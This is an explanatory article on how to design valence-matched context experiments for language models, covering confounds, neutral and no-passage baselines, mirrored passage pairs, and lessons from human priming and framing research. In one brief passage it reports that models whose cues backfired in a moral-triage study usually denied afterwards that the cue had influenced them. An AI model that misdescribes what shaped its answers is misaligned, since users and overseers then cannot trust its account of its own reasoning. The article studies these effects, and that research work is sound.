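# Designing valence-matched context experiments to test how language models reason

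## What a valence-matched experiment on a language model is

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, produces its answer from all the text it receives, including text irrelevant to the question. A valence-matched context experiment tests whether the emotional tone of such text affects the model's answer or the reasoning behind it. The experimenter places a pleasant or an unpleasant passage before a task, keeps everything else the same, and compares the results. This matters in practice because real prompts are full of incidental material, such as irritable email threads and cheerful newsletters. The method comes largely from experimental psychology, as do many of its known problems.

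In an invented example, a model reads a 150-word account of a summer fair where the sun shines, the stalls sell out and the band plays an encore. It then reads a plan to extend a town library, assesses the plan in its own words and ends with a probability, from 0 to 100, that the work will finish on time. It answers 71. The experimenter then starts afresh with a gloomy account of the same fair, in which rain empties the field and the band goes home early. The model answers the same question with 58.

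The two numbers aren't enough to conclude that gloom made the model pessimistic. The model might well have answered 58 on a second try after the cheerful passage. Wet weather also delays building work, so a careful assessor might lower the estimate because of the rain, whatever the tone of the story. The gloomy version may also have been longer or more agitated. A confound is anything other than the intended difference that varies between conditions and could explain the result.

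Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a text or its subject is, on a scale from negative to positive. Arousal is how calm or agitated a text is, so a furious letter and a mournful one can have the same valence but differ greatly in arousal. Experimenters can easily vary both at once by mistake. In *Cross-modal Transfer of Valence or Arousal from Music to Word Targets*, Armitage and Eerola (2022) describe an earlier experiment with sounds in which the negative ones were also notably higher in arousal, so nobody could tell which dimension had the greater effect. A text about a rained-off fair would have the same problem if it included screaming children and a collapsing tent, because those details raise arousal as well as making the text more negative.

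The context passage is the text placed before the task to influence the answer (a one-sentence version is a cue). The target task is the question that follows the passage, and it is identical in all conditions. The valence effect is the average outcome after negative passages minus the average outcome after their positive counterparts. The definition uses averages because of how a model produces text.

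### How an answer comes out of a model

Researchers usually access a model through its programming interface, where their program sends a block of text, called the prompt, and receives text back. Chat apps are less suitable because they add their own instructions to the prompt, and sometimes notes from earlier conversations.

The model builds its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the text and starts the calculation again. This drawing is called sampling. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how much chance enters:

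p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over all tokens j.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the split becomes 69 to 31, and at 2 it becomes 55 to 45. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 100 percent. Even near zero, identical prompts sometimes produce different answers, because the provider's computers group requests differently from moment to moment, which changes how rounding errors add up. Some providers also fix the temperature of certain models, so the experimenter has to use that setting.

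A word sampled early in an answer can change the rest of it. If "weather" appears in the first sentence of the library assessment, later sentences will probably discuss the weather too. Experimenters therefore collect repeats, which are additional answers sampled from the same model with the same prompt. Fifty repeats after the cheerful passage might range from 52 to 83 with an average of 70, and both the 71 and the 58 would fall inside that range.

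Many current models also write a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards its answer. The trace can be far longer than the answer, and some providers release only a summary of it. The software samples the trace in the same way, and the final probability depends on what the trace contains. A gloomy passage could change which risks the model lists for the library, or it could change only the final probability. An experimenter who records only that probability can't tell which happened.

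### Two uses of "valence-matched"

Repeats deal with chance. Confounds call for matching, and here the vocabulary is awkward, because people use "valence-matched" for two nearly opposite things.

Sometimes it describes two passages with opposite valence that are alike in everything else: length, topic, style, arousal, information. Such passages form a mirrored pair, which is what the sunny and rainy fairs were trying to be. Elsewhere it describes passages with the same valence and different content. A gloomy story about a choir whose concert goes badly is a valence-matched control for the gloomy fair. (Psychologists have a further use. Deutsch and Gawronski (2008), in *When the method makes a difference*, write of "matching valence" when a word and the stimulus just before it are both pleasant or both unpleasant.)

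A full design needs both comparisons. Here are invented averages, over many repeats, for two stories that readers have rated equally cheerful in one version and equally gloomy in the other:

| Story | After cheerful version | After gloomy version | Valence effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer fair, in sun or rain | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| Choir concert, good or bad | 70 | 69 | −1 |

An experimenter who used only the fair story would report that gloom lowers the answer by ten points. The choir story is just as gloomy but hardly changes the answer, so the rain is a likelier cause than the tone. Using only the two gloomy passages would not be enough either. Their nine-point difference shows that content matters, but the experimenter needs the cheerful versions to tell whether tone adds anything. If both rows had come out at −10, tone would be a much better explanation than rain, though two stories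 are still very few.

### Priming, mood induction, framing and anchoring

Psychologists have studied how incidental material affects judgement under several names, and writers on language models tend to use them loosely.

Priming means exposing someone to one thing so that related things come to mind more easily. People generally recognise the word "doctor" faster after "nurse" than after "cat". In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (2024), Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues distinguish this semantic priming from social priming, the much bolder claim that a passing cue also changes attitudes and behaviour. They cite a report that people primed with the word "professor" did 13 percent better on a trivia test than people primed with "soccer hooligans". Affective priming is the kind closest to tone. A pleasant or unpleasant stimulus appears just before a target, and people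 classify the target faster when the two match in valence. Armitage and Eerola report a consensus that this effect decays after about 250 milliseconds, and Deutsch and Gawronski showed that the same manipulation can have opposite effects on two otherwise equivalent measures.

Mood induction tries to change a person's feelings, often openly. In the best-known procedure, which Emmett Velten published in 1968, participants read 60 sentences aloud and tried to feel the mood they suggested. According to *Gradual positive and negative affect induction*, both the elating and the depressing series opened with "Today is neither better nor worse than any other day" and grew steadily more emotional. In *The manipulation of affect*, Joseph, Chan and colleagues (2020) pooled 874 samples with 53,509 participants and found that such procedures changed reported feelings by an average of 1.32 standard deviations.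 That figure does not show what people would then conclude about a building project.

How much of the effect comes from text is also unclear. In *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures* (2019), Marcusson-Clavertz, Kjell and colleagues gave 445 people four minutes of film and then four of music. During the music, some people read Velten-style sentences and others closed their eyes and tried to enter the mood. Reported joviality and sadness rose by about 1.3 standard deviations relative to neutral conditions, and readers and non-readers did not differ significantly. The researchers also noticed a confound in Velten's materials. His happy and sad sentences are about the reader, while his neutral ones state facts, such as that Utah is the Beehive State, so a comparison with neutral mixes tone with self-reference. To fix this, they wrote neutral sentences about the self, such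 as "I buy groceries just like everyone else".

Framing changes the wording of the decision itself but not the facts. In the classic problem from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. People tend to prefer the certain option. When the same outcomes are described as deaths (400 die for certain, or a two-in-three chance that all 600 die), people tend to prefer the gamble.

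Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they saw earlier. People who first see a figure that is clearly too high for the distance from San Francisco to New York give higher estimates than people who first see one that is clearly too low.

A prompt with a context passage is laid out like a priming study, with unrelated material first and no instruction to use it. The passage's content is closer to mood induction, because it is connected, emotional prose instead of a single word. It isn't framing, because the target task keeps the same wording in every condition. It becomes anchoring only if the passage includes an irrelevant number, such as a remark that the fair's new pavilion opened 14 months late. These distinctions matter for predictions. Borgia's (2026) honors thesis, *The Effect of Emotional Context on Affective Appraisal*, compared mood induction with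 primes that people could and could not consciously see, and found that the influence of valence differed between them.

### Why psychologists became strict

Social priming has by far the worst record of these four, which is a concern because valence-matched experiments use the same layout. The standard measure here is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

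In 1996 John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences that contained words linked to old age, such as "Florida". They ran the experiment twice with 30 students each time, and Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) gives the effect sizes as 1.04 and 0.79. *Behavioral Priming* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2012) repeated the study with 120 students and used hidden infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. Primed students took 6.27 seconds to walk the corridor and the others took 6.39, a difference well within chance.

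Doyen and colleagues' second experiment is more instructive for anyone who designs passages. They told half of a new group of experimenters to expect primed participants to walk slower and the other half to expect them to walk faster, and made sure each experimenter could see who had received the prime. When experimenters expected slower walking, the sensors recorded 6.95 seconds for primed participants and 6.52 for the rest. When they expected faster walking, the times were 6.07 and 6.01, which is no real difference. The experimenters' expectations were therefore a confound. Work on models has an equivalent problem, because the person who writes both passages or scores the answers usually knows which result would be interesting.

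Some researchers still believe in priming. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, combined 351 studies and found an average effect of 0.37, which held up under several corrections for publication bias. Mac Giolla and colleagues counted only the 70 close replications. Twelve of the 18 whose teams included an original author succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did, and the average effect in those 52 was 0.002. The independent replications deserve more weight because no statistical correction can fully make up for failed studies that were never published. According to Replication Index, the preregistered studies in Dai and colleagues' collection, whose plans were recorded beforehand, have an average effect of 0.02.

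Framing and anchoring fared very differently from priming in the 2014 Many Labs project. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples and reported the results in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*. Two were priming effects: a small American flag in photographs was supposed to make people more conservative, and a faint background of banknotes was supposed to make them approve more of the social system.

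| Manipulation | Original *d* | Many Labs *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, four questions | 0.93 (average of 15 questions) | 1.17 to 2.42 |
| Gain or loss framing | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| Flag priming | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Money priming | 0.80 | −0.02 |

Yarkoni (2013), in *What we can and can't learn from the Many Labs Replication Project*, cautioned that the organisers had picked several effects, including anchoring, because they had already replicated many times, so the project's overall success rate means little. The contrast between the rows is still informative because the same participants did all of these tasks. Framing and anchoring act on the question or on the quantity people are estimating. The flag and the banknotes were unrelated to the questions, and a well-made context passage is likewise unrelated to the library.

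### What changes when the subject is a model

A model accessed through its programming interface keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the experimenter can give it the cheerful fair, the gloomy fair and both choir stories in separate requests, and it starts from the same state each time. A person who had read the cheerful fair story would still have it in mind when reading the gloomy one.

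Repeating a trial on a language model is also quick. Replication Index calculates that if the true effect of the old-age words were 0.42, a study with 30 students would have had only about a 20 percent chance of detecting it, and two such studies would both detect it about 4 percent of the time. Kahneman urged priming researchers to pool their resources, and 400 participants would have given them about a 98 percent chance of finding an effect of 0.40. Collecting 400 answers from a model may take a few minutes.

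But 400 repeats are closer to one participant answering 400 times than to 400 participants. They give a precise estimate of how this model responds to this passage, but no evidence about other models or other gloomy passages. Klein and colleagues could show that their effects varied little from sample to sample because they had 36 samples, whereas an experimenter with a single model has only one. Effect sizes don't carry over from humans either, because the spread among people reflects differences between people, while the spread among repeats comes from random sampling of the model's output, and a lower temperature usually shrinks it. A ten-point shift is a *d* of 0.8 if the answers have a standard deviation of 12.5 points, and a *d* of 4 if the standard deviation is 2.5.

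The last difference is harder to remove. Bargh's students had presumably never heard of the experiment they were in, but a language model has learned from text that includes the disease problem, Velten's sentences, the walking study and the arguments over them. Its answer may reproduce the published finding, or overcorrect for it, even if tone has no influence. Psychologists call it a demand effect when subjects change their behaviour because they have worked out what the experimenter is looking for, and a model can show one with no experimenter present. New passages and an unfamiliar task like the library plan lower the risk, though a model may still recognise the general form of the experiment.

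## Choosing which conditions to compare

An experimenter who has a target task must decide which passages to put before it and what to compare them with. The usual candidates are a positive passage, a negative one, a neutral one, a passage with the same tone on another topic, and no passage at all. Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Neutral passage with no passage | Does adding text change the answer, whatever its tone? |
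| Positive with neutral | Does a pleasant tone change the answer? |
| Negative with neutral | Does an unpleasant tone change the answer? |
| Negative with positive | How large is the valence effect? |
| Negative with negative on another topic | Does content matter when the tone is the same? |

The valence effect alone doesn't show which tone is responsible. Suppose the library estimate averages 61 after a story about a choir's triumphant concert and 58 after a story about a disastrous one. The experimenter could add a neutral account of the concert that covers the programme, the seating and the time of the interval. If the neutral account also gives an average of 61, the gloomy story lowered the estimate, and if it gives 58, the cheerful story raised it.

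Without a positive passage, an experiment can't show whether an effect comes from negative emotion in particular or from any strong emotion. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) compared cold, neutral and distressed user messages and measured how strongly six commercial models endorsed a premature decision. The average endorsement score from one judge model rose from 27.9 after neutral messages to 41.8 after distressed ones. The task details were identical in every condition, so they can't explain the rise. But the study had no joyful condition, so any strong emotion might have raised the score, not only distress.

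### Why "no passage" can't be the only baseline

The simplest baseline is the target task on its own. But adding a gloomy passage also makes the prompt longer and introduces irrelevant material, and either of these changes could affect the answer by itself.

Even a short, bland sentence placed before a prompt can change a model's predictions. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave small open models incomplete statements such as "The capital of Germany is" and measured the score *z* for the correct next token. In their main example, adding "Computers are useful" at the start lowered the score for "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. The single word "Calculator" lowered it by only 0.2. An experimenter who compared a gloomy sentence with no sentence could mistake this general interference for an effect of tone.

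Irrelevant text can also change how much a model reasons, which matters more for a task like the library assessment. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put long extracts from Shakespeare's plays before mathematics and science problems, and all five of their main models wrote shorter reasoning traces. For one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened the average trace by 18 percent. A 150-word passage is about 200 tokens, which is roughly in that range. The researchers also cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and let the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21 percent of cases with no added text, 26 percent with 128 tokens of added text, and 46 percent with 16,000.

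*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance fell by at least 7 percent when researchers padded prompts with 30,000 tokens of blank space. A context passage is far shorter, so distraction is probably a bigger worry than length.

A neutral passage of the same length deals with both problems, because every prompt then contains a similar amount of extra text. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) used this kind of control in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*. To test whether a declared set of values changes a model's choices, they compared it with an irrelevant preamble rather than with the question alone, reasoning that any preamble shifts the answers.

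Neutral passages also have content, so a single one may have an effect of its own. *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments* (Porter and Velez, 2021) found that survey researchers used such placebo texts inconsistently. It recommends averaging over many neutral texts when nobody knows exactly what the placebo has to control for. Porter and Velez used GPT-2, an early language model, to write 5,000 of them for two experiments with 2,975 participants. A dozen would still be much better than one. A "no passage" condition is also worth including because it takes little extra work and shows how the model answers by default.

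### Crossing valence with topic

A neutral passage doesn't show whether the topic matters. In Kukreja and colleagues' example, "The capital of France is Paris" raised the score for "Berlin" by 1.8, although that sentence is no more cheerful than the one about computers. Experimenters therefore need to vary the topic as deliberately as the tone.

For the library plan, another building project is an obvious related topic. The experimenter writes one mirrored pair about a village hall whose renovation goes well or badly, and another about the choir's concert. This is a two-by-two design, with two tones for each of two topics. Here are invented average probabilities that the library work will finish on time, to set beside an average of 60 with no passage:

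| Topic | After positive passage | After negative passage | Valence effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (choir concert) | 61 | 58 | −3 |
| Related (village hall) | 66 | 48 | −18 |
| Related minus unrelated | +5 | −10 | −15 |

The valence effect is −3 points for the choir, the unrelated topic, and −18 points for the hall. Statisticians call this 15-point difference an interaction because the effect of valence depends on the topic.

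The bottom row compares passages with the same valence. The estimate is 48 after the gloomy hall story, ten points lower than after the gloomy choir story. If readers find the hall story gloomier, the comparison mixes tone with content and the experimenter has to rewrite one of the stories.

Running fewer conditions would lead to very different conclusions about the same model. Comparing only the gloomy hall story with no passage would show a drop of 12 points, which a researcher might well attribute to the gloom. A researcher who used only the choir pair would find a difference of three points and conclude that tone barely matters. Averaging the two topics gives −10.5, which describes neither topic well.

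The interaction could arise because the gloomy hall story, like the rain at the fair, contains evidence about building delays, or because tone matters more when the topic is close to the task. The unrelated pair measures tone more cleanly, but its effect is small, so the experimenter will need many repeats and several unrelated stories to distinguish it from zero.

### Cues that point in opposite directions

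In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) used a matched design on a large scale, mostly with one-sentence cues instead of passages. Their main task, triage, asked a model which of two groups it would prefer to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. They asked each question with no cue, with a cue favoring group A, and with the same cue favoring group B. One cue began "It would make me really happy if you favored" and then named the group. Others cited a survey, the user's own preference or vague hearsay.

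The researchers tested five model families (DeepSeek, GPT-5.2, Grok, Llama and Qwen) with and without reasoning. They also applied the method to two existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). BBQ tests for social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas covers everyday moral choices.

Their measure of a cue's effect uses odds. If a model chooses a group with frequency *f*, the odds of that choice are *f*/(1 − *f*). For a group *d*, steerability is

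s(d) = ln(odds of choosing d with a cue towards d) − ln(odds of choosing d with no cue)

and asymmetry is s(B) − s(A). A positive asymmetry means that the model is easier to push towards B, and a negative s(d) means that the cue backfired. In the researchers' worked example, a model chooses the young 60 percent of the time with no cue and 80 percent of the time with a cue towards the young. Steerability towards the young is ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.98. A cue towards the old raises their share only from 40 to 45 percent, which gives 0.20. The asymmetry is 0.20 − 0.98 = −0.78, so this model is much easier to push towards the young.

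The researchers also reran the questions with no cue and measured how far the choice rates moved, to find out how much the results would vary by chance. This movement is the noise floor in the table. An effect is significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

| Result | Triage | BBQ | DailyDilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift after a cue (percentage points) | 15.0 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
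| Noise floor (percentage points) | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Apparently neutral conditions with significant asymmetry | 44.4% | 39.3% | 8.8% |
| Significant effects that backfired | 17.7% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

The shifts are far above the noise floor, although for triage and BBQ the researchers measured that floor only with reasoning off. The asymmetry figures cover conditions in which the model had no detectable preference before the cue. The triage figure is the more reliable of the two high ones. It comes from 135 conditions and hardly changed when the researchers corrected for the number of tests, ending at 43.0 percent. The BBQ figure comes from only 28 conditions and fell to 28.6 percent after the same correction.

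A design with a single direction would have missed both the asymmetry and much of what the backfires mean. GPT-5.2 without reasoning chose the young 58 percent of the time with no cue. When the user expressed a preference for saving the young, the figure rose to 89 percent. When the user expressed a preference for saving the old, it rose to 74 percent. An experimenter with only the first cue would have concluded that the model follows the user's wishes, and one with only the second that it defies them. In fact it moved towards the young whichever group the user preferred, and it did so under all ten rewordings that the researchers tried. (When cues backfired, models usually denied afterwards that the cue had affected them.)

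A baseline with no cue is just as necessary as a cue in the second direction. In a small pilot, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether to treat patients from a private ambulance first or patients who had walked from a bus terminal. With no cue, it chose the walkers 47 percent of the time. It chose them 88 percent of the time after a statement that the chief of emergency medicine preferred the ambulance patients, and 81 percent after the opposite statement. Comparing only the two cues would show a difference of seven points and miss that each cue raised the figure by more than 30.

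The valence effect also misses any shift that both passages cause, because it subtracts the estimate after one passage from the estimate after the other. If the cheerful and the gloomy choir stories each lowered the library estimate by ten points, the valence effect would be zero, and only a comparison with a baseline would reveal the drop.

The size of these shifts is a poor guide to the effect of a context passage, because the cues openly recommended an answer. Blandfort and colleagues' control cues are closer to a context passage. They kept the form of a cue but removed the recommendation, for example by saying that the user would be really happy if the group "preferred the color purple". For DeepSeek without reasoning, the average size of the effect in log-odds fell from 2.97 to 0.71. For Llama without reasoning, an irrelevant survey about jazz had a larger effect than the survey about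 whom to save (2.94 against 1.63). Without the control, an experimenter would have concluded that Llama was responding to the survey's findings.

### Same tasks, both orders, new conversations

Blandfort and colleagues made a within-item comparison by using the same questions in every condition. In a between-item comparison, different tasks follow the positive and negative passages, so a difference in results could reflect the tasks as well as the tone.

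Suppose the experimenter adds plans for a bridge repair and a playground. The averages for the library, bridge and playground are 61, 36 and 82 after the cheerful choir story and 58, 32 and 80 after the gloomy one. The differences of −3, −4 and −2 are similar and give an average valence effect of −3, even though the plans are up to 48 points apart. If the cheerful story had come only before the playground plan and the gloomy one only before the bridge plan, the difference would have been −50, nearly all of it due to the plans.

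If the model chooses between options instead of giving a probability, the order of the options needs counterbalancing, so that each comes first in half of the trials. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that reversing the order changed 8.8 percent of choices in one study and 8.5 percent in another. Repeating 493 identical requests changed only 1.4 percent, so chance can't explain most of those changes. Some models favour a position, and others favour a letter such as A. *GYROval* (2026) concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy when a provider's interface returns only text.

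Counterbalancing can also hide a model's tendency to give the same letter regardless of order. Won and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 one dilemma 20 times in each order, and it answered B all 40 times. After counterbalancing, each option scored exactly 50 percent, as it would for an undecided model. In a valence experiment, a model like this would score 50 percent after every passage and appear unaffected by tone. The researchers recommend reporting the share of items on which a model mostly gives the same letter in both orders. For Opus, this share was 61 percent through a subscription client, 39 percent through the programming interface and 22 percent with reasoning switched on. An experimenter who finds a high share should let the model reason before it chooses, or ask it for a probability.

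Each trial also needs a new conversation. When Rodionov and colleagues placed an unrelated problem earlier in the same chat, Qwen3.5-27B's average trace on science questions fell from 12,364 tokens to 4,722. A model can also judge an item relative to those it has already rated, so *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) separates ratings given in independent prompts from ratings given with the model's previous ones visible. A model that could still see its 61 for the library might repeat it after the gloomy story to be consistent, or lower it because the contrast between the stories made the purpose of the experiment obvious.

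## Adapting framing experiments from psychology

Psychologists who study framing have spent more than forty years writing pairs of texts that give the same facts in a pleasant and an unpleasant way. Writing mirrored pairs of passages is much the same task, so the designs of framing studies, and the mistakes made in them, are more relevant here than the results. Framing puts the tone into the question itself, so the results can't predict how far a gloomy story will move the library estimate.

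The most famous pair is the disease problem, in which people choose between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave it to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. Of the 152 students who read about lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain option. Only 22 percent chose it among the 155 who read the same outcomes described as deaths.

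Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses, and that each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose the value of *x* lives is √*x*. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth 24.5/3, or 8.2, so the certain option wins. When the same outcomes count as losses, 400 certain deaths cost 20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths costs 16.3, so the gamble wins. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.)

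Later studies have mostly found smaller effects. Anton Kühberger pooled 136 framing papers in a 1998 meta-analysis and found an average *d* of about 0.3, with large differences between designs. The disease problem produced a larger effect in Many Labs, 0.60, though Heilman and Miclea cite several framing experiments that found no effect. In *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020) raised the number of people at risk to 720 to make the arithmetic harder. In their first study, 71 percent chose the certain option when they read about lives saved and 55 percent when they read about deaths, a gap of 16 points compared with 50 in the original experiment.

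### Three kinds of framing

Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, argued that results conflict partly because researchers use the word "framing" for three different manipulations. The library plan can supply examples of two of them:

| Type | Positive version | Negative version | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice | 200 of 600 people are saved for certain, or a gamble | 400 of 600 people die for certain, or the same gamble | Willingness to take a risk |
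| Attribute | The builder finishes 80 percent of its projects on time | The builder finishes 20 percent of its projects late | How people rate the builder |
| Goal | If the town approves the plan, it gains a reading room | If the town rejects the plan, it misses out on a reading room | How persuasive the message is |

Attribute framing manipulates valence most directly. It describes one property in positive or negative terms and asks for an evaluation, with no gamble involved. In the disease problem, answers depend on people's attitude to risk as well as the tone. The tone also changes unevenly, because the certain option is wholly pleasant in one version and wholly unpleasant in the other, while the gamble mixes good and bad outcomes in both. Goal framing is even further from a pure change of tone, because its two versions describe different events. Both recommend approving the plan, but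 one gives the consequences of approving it and the other gives the consequences of rejecting it.

Frames can change people's reasons as well as their choices, which makes them useful for studying reasoning. Wall and colleagues asked participants to list their thoughts one at a time before choosing, a rough human equivalent of a reasoning trace. Participants listed more arguments for the certain option than for the gamble, by an average of 1.18 when they read about lives saved and 0.41 when they read about deaths. In an exploratory text analysis in later studies, the emotional tone of the arguments predicted choices, but people's reports of their own feelings did not.

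### Equivalent descriptions and changes of emphasis

Two descriptions are equivalent if a reader can work out each from the other. "80 percent on time" and "20 percent late" are equivalent as long as every project is one or the other. "The builder finished its last school early" and "the builder finished its last clinic late" are not, even if both are true, because they state different facts, and an assessor might reasonably draw different conclusions from them.

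Changes of emphasis can have large effects on models' choices. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models a voting game in which anyone who chooses A survives and anyone who chooses B survives only if enough others choose B too. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials when the prompt stressed the voter's own survival, and in 68.8 percent when it stressed that everyone survives if most people choose B. The two prompts also differ in content, although their payoffs match in almost every case and Wang and Zhang treat them as logically equivalent. Only the first prompt states that every living human must vote, and only the first covers an exact tie. The 64.5-point difference therefore can't be attributed to tone alone.

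Even the disease problem may fail the test. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be saved. The certain option would then save between 200 and 600 people, which beats the gamble's average of 200. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, the certain option saves at most 200 and the gamble is better. Someone who reads the numbers this way has good reason to choose differently under the two wordings. In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel reported that most people read the numbers as minimums, and that the framing effect vanished when the text made them exact. Two years later, Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin used instructions and quizzes to remove the ambiguity and still found strong framing effects.

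A related objection is that the usual wording mentions only the good half of the certain option's outcome in one version and only the bad half in the other. DeKay and Dou (2024, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*) wrote nine descriptions for each frame and tested all 81 combinations on samples of 906 and 521 people. The mix of good and bad information explained much of the variation in choices, but a considerable framing effect remained. DeKay (2026, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*) replicated the result with 1,697 people, 477 of whom chose between complete descriptions.

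So the minimum reading and the missing halves probably explain part of the human effect, and the rest is real. An experimenter can deal with both problems cheaply by writing "exactly" and giving both halves in each version. (A speaker's choice of frame may still tell the listener something, which is a separate problem.)

### Four scenarios and their mirrored versions

The first framing tests on language models used models that are now obsolete. In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported a framing effect in GPT-3 on classic short scenarios, and in 2024, Gaurav Suri and colleagues found a similar effect for attribute framing in GPT-3.5. The classic scenarios may well have been in both models' training data.

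Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) provide a much better template in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. They wrote four scenarios, each with 600 units or $600,000 at risk, a safe option that keeps a third for certain, and a risky option that keeps everything or nothing.

| Scenario | Original frame | Chance that the gamble succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | Gain | 1 in 3 |
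| Reserve fund | Gain | Between 10 and 50 percent |
| Storm and town equipment | Loss | 1 in 3 |
| Wildfire | Loss | Between 10 and 50 percent |

These four have a serious confound, because each topic appears in only one frame. A model could ignore the wording but be more cautious about people and savings than about equipment and trees. If it chose the safe option 90 percent of the time for the outbreak and the fund, and 60 percent for the storm and the wildfire, the experimenter would see a 30-point gap between gain and loss wording and report a framing effect that doesn't exist.

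Chandramouli and Gernand therefore added a mirrored version of each scenario, with the same facts in the opposite frame. If the effects of frame and topic simply add up, the arithmetic is

gap in the original scenarios = frame effect + topic effect

gap in the mirrored scenarios = frame effect − topic effect

and the average of the two gaps is the frame effect. For the imaginary model the gaps are 30 and −30, which average to zero. An experimenter who wrote only a gloomy fair story and only a cheerful choir story would have the same confound, and the same cure would work.

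They also used two paraphrases of each original scenario, making 16 texts in all. Six models each answered every text 30 times under each of four conditions, which varied how much extra information the models could read. The researchers excluded one faulty run, leaving 11,519 choices. Every run was a new conversation, and the program shuffled which option came first.

The extra information was on seven cards, with titles such as "Cost", "Timing" and "Worst case". A model could choose up to two, three or four of them, or it got none and answered at once. The table gives the gap, meaning how many percentage points more often a model chose the safe option when the text spoke of gains than when it spoke of losses. Original and mirrored scenarios count equally:

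| Model | Safe choices with no cards (gain / loss) | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

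Without cards, every model showed a large framing effect, from 27 to 79 points. The effect appeared in both the original and the mirrored scenarios, so topic can't explain it.

With two cards, the gaps for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o fell to between 0 and 2 points in the original scenarios, which alone would suggest that two cards remove the framing effect. In the mirrored scenarios, however, the gaps were still 22 and 29 points. Nearly all of the remaining gaps came from the outbreak scenario, in the version where "400 people will die for certain". The blunt mention of death may be responsible, or the models may have recognised a textbook problem. Readers may also not treat "saved" and "die" as exact opposites.

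The smaller gaps with cards don't show that information makes models less sensitive to wording, because most of the cards favoured the safe option. The gamble came with later or less certain timing, worse side effects and wider damage if it failed, and only the "Benefits" card gave an advantage for it. GPT-4.1 already chose the safe option every time under gain wording, so anything that pushed it towards safety could only raise its rate of safe choices under loss wording and shrink the gap, even if it remained just as sensitive to the frame. The "Worst case" card also supplied the missing half of the gain description, for example that 400 people are not saved. The prompt changed too, since models answered in two steps with cards and in one step without them.

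GPT-4o-mini doesn't fit this account. Its safe choices under loss wording fell from 60 percent with two cards to 34 percent with four, even though the four cards gave it more arguments against the gamble. Its results also call for caution because, with cards, its gap differed by 35 to 48 points between paraphrases, compared with 12 points or less for four of the other models.

The researchers also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students, always with the two gain scenarios first. When students had opened no card or one card, they chose the safe option 69 percent of the time under gain wording and 49 percent under loss wording. It is unclear how much of that difference was due to framing, because the students never saw the mirrored versions and may have been tired by the end.

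### Why studies of models disagree

All six models in that experiment answered without reasoning first. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models and found a sharp divide between conversational and reasoning models. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were sensitive to the frame, the order of the options and whether the prompt asked for an explanation. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were largely insensitive to all three. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused the difference.

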